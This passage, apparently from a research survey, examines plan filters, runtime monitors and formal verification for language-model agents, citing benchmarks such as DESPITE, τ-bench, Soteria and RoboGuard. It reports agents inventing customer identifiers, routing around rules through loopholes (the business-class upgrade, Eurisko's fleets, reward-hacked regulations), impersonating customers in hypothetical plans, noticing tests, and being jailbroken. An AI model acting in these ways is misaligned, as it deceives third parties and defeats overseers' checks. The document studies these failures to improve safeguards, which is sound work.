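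The theorem does not establish that irreversible actions are harmless. If Earth approves a removal, the rover ruins the connector and the theorem still holds, because approval was the precondition. An office agent would have many more irreversible actions than the rover. The purchasing agent cannot unsend an email, so a designer would need to write preconditions for almost everything it says to anyone outside the firm, and find a way to measure them.

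### How a true proof can accompany a harmful outcome

Suppose the purchasing firm has translated its rules correctly and has a valid proof that plan A, the honest purchase, obeys them. Someone outside the firm can still get hurt because the world differs from the model.

The world model may lack a fluent that a rule depends on. Suppose the supplier has 100 parts in stock and has promised 40 of them to a hospital by telephone, but the world model represents only written orders. The firm's rule is "never take parts promised to someone else". In the model, nobody has a claim on the parts, so the proof succeeds. The agent buys all 100 and the hospital goes short. If a language model translated the rule, it may have written "never take parts on another customer's written order", the closest rule the world model could express, and that wording would hide the gap.

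Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, expect gaps between rules and models to become more common when programs learn world models from data. People who build a model by hand usually write the goal alongside it and have to think about what each fluent means. With a learned model, the person setting the goal may not know which fluents exist, or may misread one. In their example, the user may not know how small an object has to be for the predicate "small" to apply. Similarly, a manager using a purchasing model could take the fluent "available" to mean "free to sell" when it actually means "on the shelf".

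Their paper, which argues a position and reports no experiments, also describes an advantage of learned models. A large learned vocabulary might include terms for side effects that the user never considered, which would let a planner avoid them. This requires the learning program to record effects of an action beyond those that help with the task.

The model may also describe an action's effects wrongly. Suppose the agent can tick a box marked "combine deliveries", and the model lists a lower freight charge as the only effect. But the supplier holds every order in the combined shipment until the last one is ready, so the other customer's parts arrive a week late. A rule against delaying other customers cannot prevent this, because the model contains no delay. The lunar simulations included an error of this type. Huang and colleagues classed ordinary picking up and putting down as reversible,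 but in five runs an item ended up off any support, and the rover had no way to pick things up from the ground. The theorem still held, because the model did not define these actions as irreversible.

Other people can act while the agent carries out its plan. Suppose a supplier has 100 unreserved parts at 9:00, so the agent's plan to buy them is harmless. At 9:05 another customer buys 30. At 9:10 the agent sends its order, and the supplier's system fills it partly from the parts that customer has just bought. The rover's executor deals with such changes by reading the changeable facts immediately before it acts, but a web shop's stock can change in the second between reading and ordering. The supplier could close that gap, though the agent could not, by offering an order that goes through only if 100 unreserved parts remain at the moment of purchase.

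Finally, a step in the plan may be too abstract. Suppose the plan contains the step "obtain the supplier's permission", whose only effect is that permission becomes true. A language model carries out the step by writing to the supplier's help desk and posing as the other customer. The help desk grants access, the agent logs in, and the trace satisfies the permission rule, as the proof said it would. For the proof to cover what happens, every way of carrying out a step must have only the effects listed in the planning model, and the plan must be detailed enough to include every fact that a rule mentions. Here, checking the rule against false statements would have required the plan to include the individual emails.

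Better models can narrow all these gaps, but no proof inside the model can show that they are closed. That requires observation, such as measuring sensor error rates, as Huang and colleagues did, or comparing the model's predictions with the supplier's records afterwards.

### What a monitor can enforce

A runtime monitor avoids some of these problems by watching what actually happens. But it can detect only what has already happened, which limits the rules it can enforce. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that if a monitor watches a single execution and can only stop it, the monitor can enforce only "safety properties". In this technical sense, which is narrower than the everyday one, a rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point and nothing that follows can undo it.

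A monitor can enforce "Never log in without permission" by stopping the agent just before the login. It can't enforce "Pay for everything that is delivered" this way, because the agent might still pay later, and stopping it would prevent that payment.

With a deadline, the monitor can detect a violation if the invoice is unpaid at the end of the tenth day, but it still can't prevent one. A monitor with more powers could pay the invoice itself. A planner can also handle this rule, by rejecting any plan that ends with the invoice unpaid. Among the PDDL3 patterns, a monitor can enforce "always", "at-most-once" and "sometime-before" on its own, but not "sometime" or "sometime-after".

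Other rules can be checked only by comparing executions. Suppose a supplier has told the purchasing agent its lowest acceptable price in confidence, for a different deal, and the firm has promised not to use the information. The agent then offers $46 a part. This trace does not show whether the agent used the information, because it might have offered $46 anyway. To check, we have to determine whether the agent would have made a different offer if the supplier's lowest price had been different.

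Michael Clarkson and Schneider named such requirements "hyperproperties" in a 2008 paper with that title. An ordinary property sorts individual traces into good and bad ones, while a hyperproperty applies to the whole set of traces that a system can produce. The confidentiality rule compares them in pairs:

for all traces t and t′, if public(t) = public(t′), then offers(t) = offers(t′)

Here, public(t) is everything the agent learned that was not secret, and offers(t) is every offer it made. Two runs that differ only in the secret must contain the same offers.

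A program with a model of the agent can check whether the agent's offers depend on a secret by running two copies side by side with different secrets and testing whether their offers ever differ. A monitor watching only one run cannot make this comparison. Running two copies turns the comparison into an ordinary rule about the pair, but if one copy has 1,000 states, the pair has up to a million.

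The do-no-harm test and the test for intention both depend on executions that never took place. A monitor therefore needs a world model to apply them, and errors in that model can again make the results wrong.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose systems with a world model, a specification and a verifier, an approach they call Guaranteed Safe AI. The guarantee can be a proof, a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a limit that improves with more computation. They want society to decide how much risk is acceptable, ideally by collective deliberation.

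The present state of AI has been compared with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. After engineers developed a better theory of structures, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade. Theory can also help when conditions change, which is a weakness of testing alone. A self-driving car may cover a million miles without a failure, but that result may no longer apply if other drivers learn to drive more aggressively around it. An AI system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

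One objection is that no one can specify harm for a machine when philosophers disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are difficult to formalise in general. They reply that formal definitions exist, including the causal account by Beckers and colleagues, that a definition for one setting may be easier to write, and that a system can use several specifications at once. This reply is fair for a warehouse robot but weaker for a general assistant, because using several specifications does not settle what to do when they conflict.

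The world model raises a similar doubt, because no one can predict what a supplier's staff will do next week. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model should include all the future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, err towards including too many. It can list everything the staff might do, and the verifier then shows that none of it leads to a violation. But a list that includes too much can make every plan fail. If the staff might fill any order from someone else's parts, the verifier can't approve even plan A. Similarly, allowing for possible drift in Vermaelen and Holvoet's robot left many cells on its grid with no safe action.

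The lunar theorem partly answers the practical objection that modern AI systems are too complicated to verify, because it covers only a small executor and not the language model. Engineers still have to test the sensors and action descriptions, but these are much easier to measure than a language model's intentions. This answer works when there is a short list of dangerous actions with observable preconditions, but it is less convincing when the dangerous action is a persuasive sentence.

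### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a programme called Safeguarded AI to put these ideas into practice. Its founding director was David Dalrymple, the proposal's first author. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, that the original aim, set out in early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in business and safety-critical work. Technical Area 1 of the programme develops the tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs. Technical Area 2 was to supply the machine learning.

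The programme's plans have since changed. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists an £18 million call for a single team to lead the second phase of the machine-learning work. ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In an interview published by ARIA (2025) that November, the programme's leadership said it would more likely than not have chosen no team. It now expected ordinary progress in frontier models to deliver many of the abilities the money was meant to fund.

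The programme now concentrates on a more ambitious version of Technical Area 1, with Nora Ammann as director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it plans to turn its tools into open infrastructure, and the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. These are sensible places to start because a program or chip design already describes precisely how something should behave, so verification involves much less guesswork than it would for a supplier's warehouse.

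A smaller project supported by the agency was closer to the purchasing example. According to its page on Manifund, a website for funding research, the plan was for language models to translate instructions into PDDL so that a symbolic planner could enforce safety constraints on an agent. The researchers also began a benchmark called SafePlanBench to test this across many models. They later closed the project and moved the work into an ARIA grant, where the benchmark is no longer the main focus. Their main result so far is a method for proving that a policy learned by trial and error obeys a rule in temporal logic. They are now trying to extend it to language-model agents.

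## What have experiments with language-model agents found?

Researchers have tested how often language-model agents need a plan filter and whether they can still do their jobs with one. A proof that no forbidden plan gets through does not settle either question. Most of the experiments used household robots and customer-service agents.

### How often models plan something dangerous without a filter

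Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models without a filter. Their benchmark, DESPITE, counts the dangerous actions in a robot's plan and classes the plan as safe only if the count is zero. The counter can also express softer rules. A higher limit would allow a plan to cause some danger, and actions that lower the count, such as mopping up a spill, would let it make up for danger it caused earlier.

The models receive only the facts from which a person would infer the danger, such as that a child is near the table, and never the counter or the danger conditions. In one task, a delivery robot arrives during a church service, and the model has to infer that the robot should wait.

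Five models produced a workable plan more than 90% of the time on the 1,044 tasks in the main comparison. The share of those plans that avoided danger ranged from 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 81% for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting.

Zhang and colleagues also wanted to measure danger avoidance separately from planning skill. To do this, they made each action's preconditions true before running it, so that they could check even a broken plan for danger. The share of tasks on which a model produced a safe, workable plan turned out to be very close to a simple product:

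safe plans ≈ workable plans × danger avoidance

Llama 3.1 405B, for example, scored 52.5% on the first factor and 52.0% on the second, which multiply to about 27%. Among the open-source models, danger avoidance barely improved with size, so the larger ones produced more safe plans mainly because more of their plans worked.

Current models may do better than these figures suggest. Zhang and colleagues ran the proprietary models in November 2025 and picked the 1,044 tasks because a panel of models had found them hard. But the task descriptions contain almost no irrelevant detail, which makes the tasks easier than real work. When the researchers added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to 50 of the tasks, GPT-5-mini still produced a workable plan almost every time, but its rate of safe plans fell by 23 points.

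Every task in DESPITE has both a dangerous solution and a safe one, which is typically one action longer. Planning software had to find both before a task could enter the benchmark. A filter that knew the danger conditions could therefore block every dangerous plan and still leave one that works. DESPITE does not test whether a language model would find that plan after a dangerous one was blocked.

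### Blocking actions in customer service

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens after a block. The experiments used τ-bench, a simulation of customer service at an airline and an online shop. The agent uses software tools to look up and change records, while another language model plays the customer. Under the company's policy, the agent must verify the customer's identity and get explicit confirmation before it makes an irreversible change. It also must not make up data.

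The agents ran on two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B with 20 billion parameters and GLM-4-9B with 9 billion. Each model attempted 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times in each of three set-ups, for a total of 2,970 episodes. In the first set-up, the agent's actions took effect immediately. In the second, a verifier with general instructions approved or rejected each action. In the third, the verifier's instructions also included the company's policy rules.

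The verifier was the same language model as the agent with a different prompt, not a symbolic filter. The agent could revise a rejected proposal, but if the verifier rejected three in a row, the third went ahead anyway.

The study's main measure is the safe success rate, the share of all episodes in which the agent completes the task without breaking any rule. If a purchasing agent got the parts in 25 of 100 episodes but lied to the supplier in 20 of those 25, its success rate would be 25% and its safe success rate 5%. Each cell in this table gives the success rate, then the safe success rate.

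| Model and tasks | No verifier | Verifier | Verifier with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant proposals, yet safe success never rose above 5.3%. Agents rarely completed tasks within the rules even without a verifier, and adding one never lowered safe success, so the blocking does not explain the low rate. For GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, adding the verifier raised safe success from one episode in 150 to eight.

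The verifier did add overhead, which is the "tax" in the paper's title. The set-ups with a verifier, which also had a separate planning step, made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many calls to the model and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

Most of the retail violations were invented identifiers. Across all three set-ups, GPT-OSS-20B used an identifier with no basis in the records in 93.7% of its retail episodes, and it committed no violations of the other two kinds. In one case, a customer who wanted to change a delivery address was reluctant to give personal details. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, found an account, and completed the task.

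The verifier could hardly have stopped the agent from inventing identifiers, because it was instructed to approve every search for a customer's identity. The 94% figure must refer to a narrower set of violations that excludes most of these inventions. Even if all 345 of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes without a verifier contained an invented identifier, about 625 of the episodes with a verifier must have contained one too. If those were the 6% of violations that the verifier missed, it would have had to block about 10,000 others, but it issued fewer than 3,000 rejections in the whole study.

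Sah and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a program that rejects any identifier that has not appeared in the results of an earlier lookup. Such a program would be a symbolic filter. Their violation counts come with a caveat, because a script labelled the violations and the researchers cross-checked its labels with GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models under test.

### Do blocked agents look for another way round?

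In their survey, Dantas and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from this study. They take it to show that an agent that cannot carry out its intended plan looks for an unsafe way to reach the same goal, and that the agents in τ-bench invented identifiers because the verifier had blocked the legitimate way.

There is little evidence for this. The John Doe case comes from the set-up without a verifier, so the agent was held up by a reluctant customer rather than a blocked proposal. The figures for invented identifiers combine all three set-ups, so we can't tell from them whether blocking made invention more common. In each of the 28 episodes where the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, it gave the same reason all three times, which suggests the agent was repeating itself.

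After a single rejection, the verifier accepted the agent's next proposal more than 95% of the time. Some of those replacements may have been unsafe in a new way, but Sah and colleagues do not report how many. Counting unsafe completions, agents completed the task in 18.7% of episodes with a rejection and no software error, compared with 21.3% of episodes with neither. Rejections seem to have made little difference to whether agents finished.

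The survey also lists "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate) as one of the field's main claims, although safe success did not fall in any of the study's comparisons. Dantas and colleagues do give the claim their lowest certainty rating, because it rests on one study. That study supports the more modest conclusion that catching most bad actions does not make a weak agent complete its tasks properly. Stronger agents may well look for ways around a block. Researchers could test this by comparing how often an agent breaks a second rule just after a block with how often it does so at other times.

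Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models would require them to fail a task rather than work around a rule (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, September 2026).

Agents can also complete more tasks when rules are enforced. Dantas and colleagues describe a system called Agent-C, which intervenes while the model is still writing a forbidden tool call and generates a permitted one instead. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task completion rate rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Blocking an action may reduce task completion less when the agent has a permitted action to take next.

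### Giving the agent a verified plan

In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) make an agent write a plan before it acts. A program verifies the plan against formal rules, and a runtime monitor then checks each action as the agent carries out the plan.

Soteria uses two kinds of rules. A tool contract states what must be true before the agent calls a tool and what will be true afterwards. A policy rule concerns the whole sequence of calls. For example, an airline's agent may cancel a reservation only if it has first checked that the customer has not already flown part of the trip:

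∀c: cancel. ∃c′: no-flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

In words, every call c that cancels a reservation must come after some call c′ that checked the same reservation and returned "true". The symbol ≺ means "happened before". Other rules track where data came from. For instance, the amount of a refund must come from looking up the reservation being refunded. This is similar to the check on identifiers that Sah and colleagues suggest.

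The plan is a "guarded transition system", which is essentially a flowchart. Its boxes are stages of the task, and its arrows are tool calls. An arrow may carry a guard, a condition that must be true before the agent can follow it. Suppose a customer asks the agent to cancel reservation RES123, and the policy also requires that the customer booked within the last 24 hours. (The benchmark's full policy has other grounds for cancellation, such as insurance.) The language model writes this plan:

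1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate the number of hours since booking.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel. Otherwise, decline.

The verifier checks three properties. To state them, let Σ(s) be everything that the plan guarantees about its data when it reaches stage s.

Tool contracts require that if an arrow with guard g calls a tool with precondition P, then Σ(s) ∧ g must imply P. The cancellation tool needs a valid reservation ID, and the plan has one.

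**Progress** requires that the plan can reach every stage and never gets stuck. At a stage s with guards g₁ to gₙ, at least one guard must always hold, so Σ(s) must imply g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ. The guards "24 or less" and "more than 24" cover every case. If the second guard were "more than 48", a booking made 30 hours ago would satisfy neither, and the agent would be stuck.

For each path through the flowchart, the verifier logs the tool calls the agent would make, then tests every policy rule against that log at the end of the path. The path that cancels the reservation has no check for flights already flown, so the plan fails.

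The verifier reports the broken rule to the model, which can fix the plan by adding the missing check after step 1 and declining if the customer has already flown. The model gets up to eight attempts. If none passes completely, Soteria continues with the plan that came closest and warns the model about the unverified rules.

The model may still depart from a verified plan while carrying it out. For example, it might look up RES123 and immediately try to cancel. The monitor adds the proposed call to the trace, detects that the call would break the rule, and blocks it with a message naming the missing check. The model runs the check, gets the answer "true", finds that the customer booked 12 hours ago, and cancels. Throughout, the model can see the rest of the flowchart, so it can choose a permitted step after a block.

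Soteria also has a strict mode, which allows only the calls in the plan. If the customer also asked about reservation RES456, strict mode would block the lookup, a false reject. The ordinary mode would allow it because no rule forbids it.

### What 100% conformance means

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from a newer version of τ-bench, and 43 longer computer tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark. They used four language models and compared Soteria with four alternatives. One was the same model with no guardrail, and another was NeMo Guardrails, in which a language model judged each call. The other two, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, were rule-based monitors.

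With Soteria, every run of every model obeyed every rule. The best result for any alternative was 93% of tasks without a violation.

Most of this perfect score follows from the design. The researchers counted violations using the same rules that the monitor enforces, and the monitor blocks any call that would break one. The score depended on the models' behavior only for duties, such as a rule in Toolathlon that the agent must read a file back after writing it. Blocking calls cannot make an agent do something, so Soteria requires the plan to include the duty and checks for unmet duties at the end of the task.

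The score covers only the 98 rules He and colleagues wrote. Writing them took a few hours per benchmark, and a language model produced the first draft. The researchers also corrected wrongly translated rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. A firm that gave its agent new tasks every day would discover some wrong or missing rules only after the agent had acted.

In one run without Soteria, a customer asked GPT-5.4-mini to cancel two reservations. The model upgraded one of them to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both. He et al. call the upgrade an unintended workaround that the policy does not permit, and note that Soteria would have blocked the cancellation until the model checked for flights already flown. But their formal rules allow cabin changes and accept a business-class booking as grounds for cancellation. An agent that made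 the upgrade, looked up the reservation again, checked for flights already flown and then cancelled would therefore satisfy the cancellation rules.

The success rates are more informative than the conformance figures. This table gives the share of tasks that agents completed without a violation, first for the best alternative and then for Soteria:

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
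| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% / 60.0% | 20.2% / 35.1% | 2.3% / 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% / 62.0% | 38.6% / 45.6% | 2.3% / 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% / 70.0% | 31.6% / 56.1% | 4.7% / 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% / 88.0% | 46.5% / 90.4% | 11.6% / 18.6% |

Soteria averages 47%, compared with 27% for the best alternatives. Even with no guardrail, Opus 4.6 completed 52% of the airline tasks without a violation, so the near-zero rates that Sah and colleagues found are probably largely due to the small models they used.

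Some of Soteria's gain has little to do with safety. On retail tasks that required a change to the records, unguarded Opus 4.6 made the expected type of change only 57% of the time. In 23 tasks it gathered the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. With a plan that specified when to act, it always made the change.

If rule violations are ignored, an unguarded agent can complete more tasks than a guarded one. On Toolathlon, unguarded Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the tasks, against 18.6% with Soteria, though it broke a rule in more than half of the tasks it completed. Some violations matter more than others, since Toolathlon's rules include both a ban on deleting things in a production system and a requirement to list a folder's contents before writing to it.

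Soteria cost two to seven times as much per airline task as the unguarded model because it writes a new plan each time the customer replies. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, it was cheaper than the unguarded version for all four models.

### Which parts of Soteria did the work

He and colleagues added Soteria's components one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Components | GPT-5.4-mini: safe success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success | Violations |
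|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, with no checks | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| + verification of the plan | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| + sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| + runtime monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Sub-plans are ready-made, verified plans that the model can combine, each covering a standard procedure such as a refund. They make the full plans much easier to verify. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

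Yet verifying the plan prevented few violations. This is unsurprising because a model can ignore a verified plan, and some plans never pass. The monitor prevented all the remaining violations and raised safe success by 10 points for one model and 24 for the other. These agents often recovered after being blocked, which is evidence against the idea that blocking usually leaves an agent stuck or leads it to another violation.

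The experiment does not show how much the plan helped the agents recover, because He and colleagues never ran their monitor without a plan. AgentSpec, a monitor without a plan, reached 50% and 36% on the same tasks. But it also missed some violations, so the lack of a plan may not explain the whole difference.

Soteria's advantage over AgentSpec is also uncertain for GPT-5.4-mini. The main results come from a single attempt at each task. When the researchers repeated the airline tasks five times and allowed Soteria only three attempts at a plan, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria again had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run.

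### Filters on robots

A robot's own user may try to make it do harm. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) tested a filter called RoboGuard on a wheeled robot whose planner was the language model GPT-4o. They attacked the planner with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training.

A designer gives RoboGuard rules in English, such as "do not harm humans". A second language model uses a map of nearby places and objects to translate these rules into temporal logic that fits the robot's surroundings. For example, if the map shows an emergency exit in region 2, a rule about keeping exits clear might become G ¬goto(region 2), meaning "never go to region 2". The second model does not receive the user's instructions, so a malicious user cannot use them to change the translation.

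RoboGuard checks the planner's proposal against these formulas using an automaton. If the proposal passes, the robot carries it out. If not, RoboGuard replaces it with behaviour that satisfies the formulas. RoboGuard reduced the rate of unsafe plan execution under attack from 92.3% to under 2.5%, and Ravichandran and colleagues report no loss of performance on safe plans.

The RoboGuard paper also proves that the final plan always satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposes. If the software matches the proof, any unsafe plan that got through must have satisfied formulas that missed the danger. The weak point is therefore probably the translation of safety rules into formulas. Language models often get this translation wrong, and RoboGuard repeats it for each new map without anyone checking the result. The map is another possible weak point, because a formula cannot protect a person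 the robot's sensors have missed.

A symbolic planner can also repair a bad proposal, as Weld and Etzioni's did when it archived a file before deleting it. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models in a system called SCLPlan. A language model first translates the task into a formal goal, and a symbolic planner searches for a plan to achieve it. If the planner fails, the language model proposes one action at a time. The planner checks each action's preconditions, and if any are false, it looks for actions that would make them true. For example, if the model proposes putting an apple in a closed box, the planner can add a step to open the box.

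With GPT-4o as the language model, the share of tasks completed was:

| Tasks | Language model alone | With precondition checks | Full SCLPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134 simulated household tasks | 61.9% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| 16 harder simulated tasks | 31.2% | 75.0% | 93.8% |
| 10 tasks on a real four-legged robot | 50% | 70% | 100% |

The symbolic planner alone completed three of the ten real-world tasks. It failed one that required asking a person about a missing bag, and no designer could have listed all the possible answers in advance. In the harder simulated tasks, it almost never found a complete plan, so the language model did most of the planning. These samples are small. GPT-4o completed three more of the 16 tasks with the full system than with precondition checks alone, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini completed one fewer.

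Byrd and colleagues measured task success, not harm, and their preconditions describe what the robot can physically do. A designer could add safety rules as preconditions, but automatic repair would then be risky. Suppose the purchasing agent may redirect another customer's order only if that customer has cancelled it. A planner that tries to make every precondition true would look for a way to get the customer to cancel. The designer would have to mark the cancellation as something the agent may observe but must not cause.

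### What bounded tasks can and cannot show

The customer-service benchmarks come with a written policy, a fixed list of tools, and a database that shows whether the agent finished the job. A program can therefore score both success and violations, so researchers can compare filters, measure any loss of task success, and see which component was responsible for the results. Some of the rules also protect third parties. For example, one of He and colleagues' retail rules requires an order to belong to the customer the agent is serving, which would stop an agent from carrying out plan C and taking someone else's parts.

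But their rules apply only to tool calls, so they don't stop the agent from telling a customer something false in conversation. Sending an email is a tool call, but their example email rules require only a subject line and an @ in the recipient's address. A purchasing agent under those rules could email plan B's invented quote to the supplier and still score 100% for conformance.

These tasks also have a definite end. Once the agent has cancelled RES123, it gains nothing by finding a cleverer way to do it. The results are therefore weak evidence of what an agent would try if its score rose with every dollar it saved.

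## Why do open-ended goals strain a filter?

An agent told to get "100 parts by Friday" has nothing left to do once it has ordered them. If the goal is "as many parts as possible by Friday", one more part always improves the score. Suppose the supplier has 100 parts for sale and another 100 reserved for another customer, and the agent can't get parts anywhere else. Every harmless plan then ends with at most 100 parts, while a plan that also takes the other customer's parts ends with 200.

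The planner therefore buys the stock and adds plan C. The firm could respond by forbidding the login, then by forbidding whatever the planner picks next:

| Rule the firm adds | How the best remaining plan gets the other order | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Log in to the supplier's system and redirect it | 200 |
| Never log in to another firm's system | Phone the warehouse, pose as the other customer and change the address | 200 |
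| Never pose as someone else | Pay a warehouse worker to change the address | 200 |
| Never pay a supplier's staff | Tell the other customer that the parts are faulty, so that it cancels | 200 |
| Never make a false statement | Offer to pay the supplier's penalty for breaking its contract with the other customer | 200 |

In every row, the planner obeys all the rules so far. It picks the permitted plan with the most parts and is not trying to outwit the firm. Only plans that take the other order score 200.

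The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* that designers should expect this pattern. The nearest unblocked strategy is the permitted plan most like the forbidden one.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky imagines an AI with the goal of making people happy. While it is weak, it tells jokes and organises files. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It then considers cocaine, and then inventing a drug that the penalties don't cover. The programmers forbid it to drug people by force, so it plans to build a machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to run advertisements for heroin. When they add a penalty for persuasion, the AI goes back to harmless chores and the problem seems solved. Later it becomes capable enough to alter brains directly, and by then the programmers can no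 longer edit its goal.

These programmers use penalties, but hard constraints would not have saved them, because cocaine was never in the forbidden class.

The argument has three premises:

1. The agent searches for plans that do well on some criterion. If plan X did well because it leads to the goal, a similar plan X′ may lead there too.
2. The domain is rich, meaning that X has too many neighbours for anyone to be sure of having described them all.
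3. The designers have no exact test for what they value in that domain, so they cannot simply build one into the agent.

If all three are true, removing X will tend to promote X′, and the problem will return whenever the agent becomes able to consider more plans. A period without problems after a patch is therefore weak evidence that the patch worked.

Board games can avoid this strain because they don't meet all the conditions that cause it. If a designer forbids a tic-tac-toe program to play in the centre, anyone can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them amounts to playing there. Chess has too many possibilities to check this way, but a chess program has an exact test for winning, so its programmers don't have to list bad moves one by one.

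Yudkowsky defends the third premise with the example of "poisonous", a single word for a set of molecules with a very complicated boundary. "Harmful" may be similar, in which case a handful of patches or a set of labelled examples is unlikely to trace its boundary. Human behaviour also gives the argument some support, since businesses often respond to a ban on a profitable practice by switching to a very similar one that is only just legal.

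Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments. He agreed that a system built to maximise something, minus a list of exceptions, looks hopeless, but he took this as a reason to expect that sensible people would build something else, such as an agent that does what its overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky replied that they might really disagree about whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a rich space, and he expected that approval-seeking agents would do so too. Christiano's point is a reason not to put a plan filter on an agent with an open-ended goal, since both men expected that design to fail.

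### Eurisko

Something close to Yudkowsky's story had already happened in a war game. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote a program called Eurisko that developed its own rules of thumb by experiment. He used it to design fleets for a Traveller tournament in which each player spent an imaginary trillion credits on up to 100 ships. Lenat (1983) writes in *EURISKO* that each ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten values each, so no program could try every fleet. The rulebook was in effect a plan filter. Eurisko varied its designs at random, discarded those that broke the rules, and simulated battles between the rest.

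Most entrants in 1981 brought about 20 ships, each built around one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small missile weapons. In a typical battle, the enemy lost all its ships and Eurisko had about 46 left.

Some of Eurisko's designs depended on quirks in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave each one 101. The first hit still left enough people, 100. The fleet also included one tiny ship so agile that no ordinary enemy could hit it. In the final, Lenat's opponent surrendered without firing after Lenat pointed out that, if he were losing, this ship could hold the line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and the battle would then start again.

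The organisers then patched the rules. Housman's draft *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982) proposed abolishing repairs and letting a lucky roll hit any fighter. In a companion paper, Lenat describes two more patches. Eurisko had designed fighters that carried themselves into battle instead of riding on a carrier, and the new rules banned them. The old rules also required each fleet to keep some tonnage back as fuel ships. Eurisko used warships for this and swapped them with damaged ships at the front, so the organisers made the swap slower.

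According to Lenat, these changes "introduced more new synergies (loopholes) than they eliminated". One was a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility. Eurisko's 1982 fleet was nearly the reverse of its first. Most of its ships were very fast and unarmoured, and it won again. Lenat told Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, that the organisers had published the final rules only about a week before the event. They then asked him not to come back, and said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

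The primary accounts also make the case less dramatic. Lenat reviewed the program's work after every 12 hours or so of computing and threw out rules of thumb that he thought were wrong. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win. Human players found loopholes too. A less extreme version of Eurisko's fleet came second in 1981, and Housman complains that many players used robot pilots to get round a limit on pilots. The organisers also made only one round of patches between the two wins, which is too few to tell whether they would eventually have run out of loopholes to close.

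Winning a tournament is a bounded goal, but Eurisko's search was open-ended. Each new fleet had to beat the previous one, so Eurisko could always gain by finding another loophole.

### Patching rules many times over

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) report more rounds of patching in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated systems of regulations, covering areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration, and trained a language model to score well in each. The model wrote a strategy in plain English, and a second language model worked out which actions the strategy contained and what would result.

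After each round, a new written rule banned each loophole that had worked. A strategy that broke any of these rules earned zero reward, so the rules were hard constraints. A strategy that beat the best score so far earned a bonus, which kept the goal open-ended.

For 32 of the systems, Liu and colleagues took real regulations and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. The trained model rediscovered 61.25% of these loopholes without being told to look for any. They report that patching never produced a stable set of rules, as each new rule moved the search towards loopholes that were subtler and harder to detect.

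The extra training can't be credited with the whole rediscovery figure, because the same model without it, sampled the same number of times, found 53.75% of the loopholes. It could already guess many of them and may have read about some. Training made a more striking difference to scores. In a system that rewarded social-media engagement, it reached about 25 times the best score from repeated prompting, even though the prompts included the growing list of patches. How well a set of rules holds seems to depend a good deal on how hard an agent searches for ways around them.

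### How selection finds a filter's mistakes

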